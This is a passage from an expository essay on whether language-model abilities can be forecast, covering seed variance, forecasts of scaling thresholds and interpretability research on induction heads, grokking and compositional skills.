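Du and colleagues' analysis of the Brier score, another continuous measure, helps explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth improvement. The score for each question is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. With four options, a model without any knowledge of the subject averages 1.5 if it puts all its probability on one option at random, but scores 0.75 if it gives each option a probability of a quarter. In Du and colleagues'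 experiments, the Brier score improved before the loss fell to 2.2, but it was still no better than 0.75, so the improvement didn't show that the models had learned any answers.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve at a loss of 2.2, below which scores climb gradually rather than leap. Someone who knows where the bend is can use the smooth curve for loss to calculate how large a model has to be to do better than chance. But Du and colleagues located the bend by testing models that had passed it. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens, so it can't simply be carried over to other models. They add that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

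### Differences between training runs

Training begins with random parameters and usually presents the text in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Most curves of ability against model size plot a single training run at each size, so readers can't tell from them how much the results depend on the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add long numbers, using 200 different random seeds at each model size. The models practised on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. In a similar counting task with 250 seeds, one seed gave a smooth curve and another a sudden jump, even though the data and settings were the same.

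Suppose, for example, that at four increasing model sizes, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of training runs succeed, and that a successful run scores 90 percent and a failed one zero. The average score rises evenly, from 18 to 36, 54 and 72 percent, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90 percent between the second size and the third. Someone who trains one model at each size could see the score jump or fall between any two consecutive sizes.

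The two groups remained under a continuous score based on the loss for the worst token in each answer. The addition task also had a real threshold, because no run succeeded until the models had at least three layers or, in models of fixed depth, a certain width. Most runs needed considerably more than this minimum. A researcher with one run per size could easily mistake the size at which a run happened to succeed for the smallest size that can learn the task.

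Training a large model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomized the parameters in their last layers. They then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up a tenth of the material, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Every run of the larger model scored around or above that level. The split in the smaller model remained when they measured the loss.

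This shows that luck can affect how a language model performs, but it shows less about the model's knowledge than the word "capability" suggests. Random letters would score about 25 percent on a four-option multiple-choice test, so a run that scores near zero has failed to answer in the required form. It is also not yet known whether the largest models, trained from scratch, vary as much. If they do, nobody can predict a single model's score from its size alone, but it might still be possible to predict the probability that a run succeeds.

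### Forecasting from smaller models

Snell and colleagues tried to predict a threshold using only models that had not reached it. They fine-tuned these models, giving them extra training on examples of the task. Scores then began to rise at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, and more examples moved the starting point to an even higher loss.

1. They took many saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned each on various numbers of examples, D.
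2. For each D, they estimated the loss E at which scores begin to rise, by fitting a line that is flat above E and slopes upwards below it.
3. They described how this point moves with the formula E(D) = k(log D)^α + C, choosing k, α and C to fit the data.
4. They set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

They checked the results against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tasks: MMLU, mathematical word problems, commonsense questions and judgements of grammar. They then left out the best of the small models to measure how far ahead the method could predict. For MMLU and the mathematical problems, it worked using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold, but the other two tasks required models trained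 with about half.

This is progress, because the original scores of the small models contained almost no information about the threshold. Fine-tuning supplied it, much as the biochemist learned how an enzyme would respond in the pathway by varying X2. Still, Snell and colleagues already knew the correct thresholds, and they compared several versions of their formula on the same four tasks. Their forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, was a stricter test. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of the problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, most likely between 250 and 500 billion. To check this, someone would have to train a larger model on the same text.

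A factor of four in computation is not much warning, since PaLM, the model that beat chance on Word in Context, used about eight times as much as GPT-3. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's, which successfully predicted scores from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but for abilities already above chance.

Even without a threshold, such predictions often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss by a simple formula. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, followed the formula closely. On some of the other 28, larger models did worse. On others, scores went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose in a way that is hard to extrapolate, so the exceptions were not all sudden gains.

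Some of these patterns depended on how the experiment was run. Of ten tasks that two research teams both used, three showed noticeably different trends between the teams. Scores on a commonsense test rose and fell in one team's results but improved steadily in the other's, perhaps because the teams offered different numbers of answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one team's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar to reveal one. Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods might overcome the difficulties.

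Small models more reliably predict which of several collections of text will produce the best large model. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a project called DataDecide compared 25 collections and found that models trained with 0.01 percent of the final computation could predict the better of two collections more than 80 percent of the time on several tests, if researchers used continuous scores. Guessing would be right half the time. But a developer who knows which of two models will be better still doesn't know what either will be able to do.

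### Krakauer and colleagues on what a jump can show

Krakauer and colleagues, all affiliated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, call a system emergent only if it allows a new, shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. Fluid dynamics does this for water, since an engineer can use pressure and total mass and ignore individual molecules. By this definition, a sudden jump in a model's capability is not enough to show emergence, even if it appears under every scoring method, and it is not required either.

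They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description
- such an organisation appears at a sharp transition, like the freezing of water
- the system itself uses a compressed representation of its data
- it finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities
- what it learns on one task helps it with different ones

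A rise in test scores does not establish any of these, because they all depend on how the system is organised. Krakauer and colleagues compare a sudden jump in scores to a computer program that fails until its author adds the last missing piece. The program's performance then improves at once, but nobody would call it emergent. They also doubt the comparison with freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" on a graph of language models can mean billions of interdependent parameters, a vast body of text, or both.

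Language models raise a further difficulty because they learn from text that already contains much human knowledge. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-in", as opposed to the "knowledge-out" of physics, where many simple components produce complex behaviour by following simple rules. If training has in effect programmed an ability into a model piece by piece, they see little reason to call it emergent. They do not rule out emergence in systems that learn. One candidate is a model that formed an internal representation of the Othello board after being trained only on lists of legal moves in the game. But another study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

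Krakauer and colleagues seem right that we can learn little from a jump in scores about what changed inside the model. But their definition addresses a different question from Broad's. Like Butterfield's, it allows an emergent property to be deducible from the parts, and it makes emergence an aid to prediction. Yet it doesn't help a developer foresee a jump. A program that starts to work once its last missing piece is added may not be emergent, but it will still surprise someone who can't read it. They acknowledge that there is no theory of which tasks models will manage just by growing and which require a change in their internal structure.

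### A rapid rise over calendar time

All these studies compare models by size, training computation or loss, while news reports usually compare them by date. If a developer released four models with the accuracies per token in the table above, the share of correct whole answers would rise from 1 to 82 percent. The rise would look sudden if the releases came within six months and slow if they were spread over ten years, though the curve of ability against size would be the same.

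Suppose the best score by any AI model on a new set of puzzles is 1 percent in March, 30 percent in July and 60 percent in September, each from a different model. If these were real releases, the models would differ in more than size.

This would be a rapid rise, but not evidence that scores jump as models get larger. The three models might come from different developers and differ in their training text, training methods and how long they work on each puzzle. The surrounding software could also affect the scores. If the September model scored 60 percent with the testers' standard software and 90 percent with its developer's own, model size could not explain the 30-point difference, because the model would be the same.

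Unless the developers publish how many parameters such models have and how much computation they used to train them, outsiders can't tell whether the scores rose smoothly as the companies quickly scaled up their models or jumped at a threshold somewhere between the March model and the July one. A developer could find out by training models that differ only in size, several times at each size, and giving them all the same test with the same software.

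## What knowledge of an AI model's components can foretell

The developer of a language model can print out every one of its weights, or parameters. She can delete any part of the model, replace it with a part from another model or run it by itself, and then restore the original. No biologist can do this with a cell. She also knows the laws the parts follow, because they are the arithmetic in a program that people wrote. So if she can't predict what the model will be able to do, the reason isn't a lack of access to its parts.

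For a finished model and a single prompt, she can always get the output by doing the arithmetic. This is a deduction from the parts, like a run of the Game of Life, so no output of the model meets the vertical condition. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens could receive more than 10²³⁵⁰ different prompts of 500 tokens, too many to try. To predict its behavior on the rest, she needs a shorter account of how its parts work together.

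Predicting an ability before or during training is a different problem. Training is also a calculation, so its outcome follows in principle from the text, the starting weights and the seed. But nobody knows a general way to find the outcome without doing the training, and a forecast that takes as much computation as the training is not much use.

### What counts as a component

Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a series of layers. Each layer usually contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which each combine the numbers at one token into a single new number. The last step turns the final list into a score for every possible next token.

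Researchers can identify a model's weights, heads and neurons from its program, but they have to search for other parts, such as features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something, such as the fact that the text is in French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together do a particular job. Some theorists also treat skills as parts, such as the skill of working out what a pronoun refers to.

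Prediction requires parts that do much the same thing wherever they are active, and neurons often don't. Suppose a network has four neurons and represents each feature by activating two of them. The neurons form six possible pairs, so they can represent six features, and each neuron helps represent three. If neuron 1 is active, any of its three features may be present, and deleting it damages all three. The scheme works well as long as only one feature is present at a time, but if all four neurons are active, three different pairs of features could be responsible. Researchers call this packing of features superposition. A neuron's contribution then depends on which others are active, so studying it alone reveals little.

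A common remedy is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the neurons' activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters. But it also lists the method's failures, including features that split, duplicate one another or change with the random seed. If two seeds give different lists, it is doubtful that either is the only correct way to divide the model.

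Individual weights have the same problem as neurons, since one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each. A more drastic remedy is to train the model with most of its weights forced to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that the circuits for simple tasks in such models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Deleting only the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. In Simon's terms, this training makes a model more nearly decomposable.

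*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models, including one with 70 million parameters. Both papers explain models that have already been trained and do not forecast new abilities.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models continues a repeated sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied it in 34 transformers. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers:

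1. The earlier head adds to each token information about the token before it. The word "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
2. The later head, called the induction head, starts from the final "cat", looks for a token that followed "cat" earlier, finds "sat", and raises the score of "sat" as the next word.

Induction heads work on any tokens, even random ones. They also account for some of a model's mistakes. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Once a model had developed induction heads, it became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

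Olsson and colleagues measured how well a model uses earlier text in a passage by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th.

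The second step uses the result of the first, so an ordinary one-layer transformer should not be able to do this, and the one-layer models never improved much. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that a head could mix information about each token with information about the one before it, which supplies the first step without an extra layer. If their account was right, one-layer models should now gain the ability and deeper models should gain it sooner, and both happened. Researchers could therefore use the account to predict which designs can acquire the ability, but not when a model will acquire it in a given training run.

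They also deleted individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models that had attention heads but no neurons, almost all the ability to learn from earlier text came from induction heads. They deleted no heads in their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that the two changes happened together. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later gave some reason for caution about larger models. On a task with made-up sequences, deleting the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but still did better than chance, so it probably had another way of doing part of the task.

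### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out nearly everything one small network does. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training pairs) before rising to nearly 100 percent after about 10,000. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

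The finished network adds by turning numbers into angles. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so that the angle w is k/113 of a full turn.

1. The network converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of a clock hand after a steps. It does the same with b.
2. It combines these to get the position after a + b steps:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

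Adding 113 to the total brings the hand back to the same place, so the model doesn't have to calculate the remainder separately.
3. For each possible answer c, it in effect turns the hand back by c steps and calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and less for all others.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the results, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

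The model needs several values of k because one alone barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. If all five values count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct one 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting the five frequencies, one for each value of k, from the network's output, and its performance fell to chance. When they instead deleted all the other frequencies, its performance improved slightly.

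In this example, whether the parts reveal the network's method depends on which parts are listed. The network has 512 neurons, four attention heads and, judging from its reported dimensions, roughly 227,000 weights. The method is hard to see in a list of any of these, but easy to see in a list of five frequencies. Most neurons deal mainly with a single frequency, which for 44 of them is k = 14. Deleting one of those 44 would probably do little harm, whereas deleting the whole frequency greatly increased errors.

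### Measures that changed before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the method, they could check saved versions of the network to see when the method had developed. They measured the loss when the output contains only the five frequencies, which shows how well the circuit works by itself. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network can still do from memory.

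| Epochs | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorised the training pairs and then gradually built the circuit, while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came when it discarded the memorised answers. The training procedure steadily favours smaller weights, and the circuit needs less weight than the memorised answers do.

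This is strong evidence that a sudden jump can have a gradual cause, but it is not a forecast, because the researchers learned which five frequencies to use from the finished network. Someone who examined the network after 5,000 epochs would have had to choose among about 3.8 million possible sets of five from 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, whichever those were, but this concentration rose sharply only in the last phase. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and apply them retroactively.

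Someone who had understood one of these networks could perhaps foresee the jump in the next one by watching all 56 frequencies. But she would have learned what to watch for from a whole of the same kind, as a chemist learns about silver chloride from an earlier sample, and Broad would not count that as prediction from the parts. Her prediction might also fail, because networks trained on the same task can learn different circuits. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned the same kind of addition by either of two methods, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza".

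### Abilities that need several skills

If an ability depends on several skills, a forecaster might track those skills instead of a circuit. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tested this with a small image generator that drew a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small, according to a label. They trained it on four of the eight combinations, then asked for others, such as a small blue triangle. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right, and the score was the product of those probabilities. The score stayed low and then rose suddenly, because the model learned to change colours last. An additive score from the same classifiers improved smoothly, much as Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about scoring would suggest.

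Okawa and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. If each of n skills has a probability p of being learned at each step, independently of the others, and the model never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, the model has a 63 percent chance of having a given skill after 100 steps and a 95 percent chance after 300. If an ability needs ten skills, the chance of having them all is 1 percent after 100 steps and 60 percent after 300. Needing more skills delays the ability surprisingly little. The model has an even chance of having every skill it needs after about 69 steps for one skill, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred.

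To use this for prediction, a forecaster would have to know which skills the task needs. If she overlooked an eleventh skill that the model has with a probability of only 2 percent, she would predict 60 percent when the correct figure was about 1 percent. She would also need to know how each skill will improve at sizes or times nobody has reached yet.

Accurate success rates for each skill aren't enough to predict how often a model will complete tasks that combine them, because failures may cluster, like errors in the tokens of an answer. A model that applies each of ten skills correctly 95 percent of the time could complete anywhere from 50 to 95 percent of the tasks that need all ten, depending on how much the failures overlap.

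Finally, a model may have the skills without being able to combine them. In another of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, one value of a label appeared only with pictures of small triangles. The model then drew small triangles whenever the label had that value, even when the rest of the label called for a circle, and further training did not reliably fix this. Prediction therefore requires a rule for how skills combine, and multiplication is only a guess at that rule.

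Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, derived a law of this kind from assumptions about language. They assumed that understanding each piece of text requires a small random set of skills, and that mistakes on questions about the text rise and fall with the excess loss, the part of the loss that better models can remove. According to the scaling law they used, multiplying both the parameters and the training text by ten roughly halves the excess loss.

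Arora and Goyal's main step is to join pieces of text in pairs. A pair counts as a failure if the model makes a mistake on either piece, so pairs fail about twice as often as single pieces. When a tenfold increase in scale halves the mistakes, the larger model therefore fails on pairs about as often as the smaller model failed on single pieces. Arora and Goyal showed that the larger model then has the same guaranteed competence at pairs of skills as the smaller model had at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this competence to groups of four skills. If there are 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion such groups, so the model can't have seen more than a tiny fraction of them in training.

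This prediction about larger models guarantees that a certain share of skills will reach a certain level, but it does not specify which skills or how fast the loss will fall on a particular kind of text, such as mathematics. Arora and Goyal also thought most abilities improve gradually, and preferred the term "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) does get a sharp threshold, by counting a model as able to combine skills only if a chain of links connects every pair of them. Similarly, if roads are added between towns at random, most towns become connected fairly suddenly. Composition can therefore make an ability appear suddenly or slowly, depending on what it takes to combine skills.

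### Forecasts before and during training

Induction heads are the ability for which researchers have come closest to a forecast. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula that needs no information about a model's components at all. If B is the number of passages the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, and C is the length of a passage in tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

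574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens of training. For passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens when B is 16 and about 407 million when B is 512. The number of parameters made no significant difference, and the formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Anyone can use it before training starts. But Aoyama and colleagues got its numbers by fitting a curve to runs in which induction heads had already formed, so it is a regularity learned from wholes, like those Mendeleev used.

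Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, instead derived the timing from the rules of training. For a very simple task and a modified two-layer transformer, they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, and found in experiments that three of these account for the induction head. From this they calculated that the time until the head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Broad asked for this kind of deduction, but the result does not carry over directly to real text, where Aoyama and colleagues found that longer passages led to induction heads after fewer adjustments. They attribute this to the larger amount of text in each adjustment, because changing only how often pairs of tokens were repeated had no significant effect on when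 the heads began to form.

Neither result explains why two runs with the same settings can differ. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares training runs from ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the runs with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller ones never did. Even among runs of the same size, the ability appeared at quite different times.

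They then ran a test that would be impossible with an organism, taking the first saved version that could do a task and recording its attention patterns, which show how much each head draws on each earlier token. When they put the patterns of up to 16 heads into the version saved just before, that earlier version gained most of the ability. It had evidently lacked only the right patterns. This explanation is convincing, but it came afterwards, because they could not have known which patterns to transplant without the later version.

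A signal that appears before any new ability, whatever circuit produces it, would be more useful. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tested RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions a model's internal activity takes up. For every hard task, at every model size tested, RankMe shifted before the model could do the task. The shift showed that an ability was coming but not the order in which abilities would appear, and RankMe gave no warning for easy tasks. These results cover only abilities that did appear, so they don't show how often the same shift occurs without one following.

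In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) made forecasts for individual training runs in advance and counted the false alarms. The models were two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. In 30 runs that differed only in their seeds, the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The warning sign was the formation of the first half of the induction circuit, the head that adds information about the previous token. This head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and it formed earlier in runs where the ability appeared earlier. The training loss predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

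Howe then fixed a rule, that the ability would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the warning, and tried it on new runs. It was right in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different language. But two further tests exposed weaknesses:

- In a language where knowing the previous token is useful in itself, the head formed even in models that Howe had prevented from acquiring the ability. All ten gave false alarms. Requiring some early improvement in copying as well removed them.
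- Halving the learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller, made the gap 2.27 times as long. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportion: the ability should arrive between 1.11 and 1.36 times as many steps into training as the warning. This was right in all five runs at a learning rate not tried before.

The new rule is fairly loose. A warning at step 5,000 gives a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800, which covers most of the range of the original 30 runs. The rule is therefore most useful when someone has changed the settings and has no earlier runs to go by. Howe is the preprint's only author and recorded the rules in the project's own public repository rather than with a third party, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, this result is the clearest case so far of someone correctly forecasting when an ability would appear by looking inside a model.

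### Whether these methods can scale

Optimists can point out that all these results come from about five years' work on systems that researchers can copy, take apart and retrain as often as they like. Some circuits also seem to recur in larger models. Howe found that the previous-token head also came before the ability in public models from three families that other people had trained. If circuits generally carry over from small models to large ones, researchers could learn the warning signs from small models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the broader hope that developers could prepare for abilities such as strategic planning during training if researchers could identify the loss at which those abilities tend to appear. So far this is only a hope, since Du and colleagues found their threshold by testing models that had already passed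 it.

Sparse models may help too, because warning signs are easier to find in small, separate circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes how to train a sparse model together with an existing ordinary one, so that researchers can translate between their internal activity. If the translation is accurate enough, researchers could study the ordinary model's behaviour in the sparse one.

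The first objection is the amount of work involved. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual effort to understand a one-layer network that does one kind of sum, and their measures apply only to that task. They thought that larger models would require automated analysis and measures that don't depend on the task. Large models may have hundreds of layers and, according to Olsson and colleagues, billions or trillions of parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

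More computing power and better tools might overcome these difficulties, but developers would still need to know which part of a circuit to watch for. Howe could forecast the ability to continue repeated sequences because researchers had already studied the finished circuit in many models and knew which part of it forms first. Nobody knows this for most of the abilities that worry developers. Developers also usually train their largest models only once, so they can't measure how often a warning is false. Howe suggests training some models that cannot acquire the ability, for instance by removing the relevant text from their training data, to see whether the warning appears anyway.

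This could work for an ability that some smaller model already has. If an ability first appears in the largest model, researchers have no finished circuit to study beforehand. They could only work from the skills that the ability would need, and they would have to identify those skills without having seen any model combine them.
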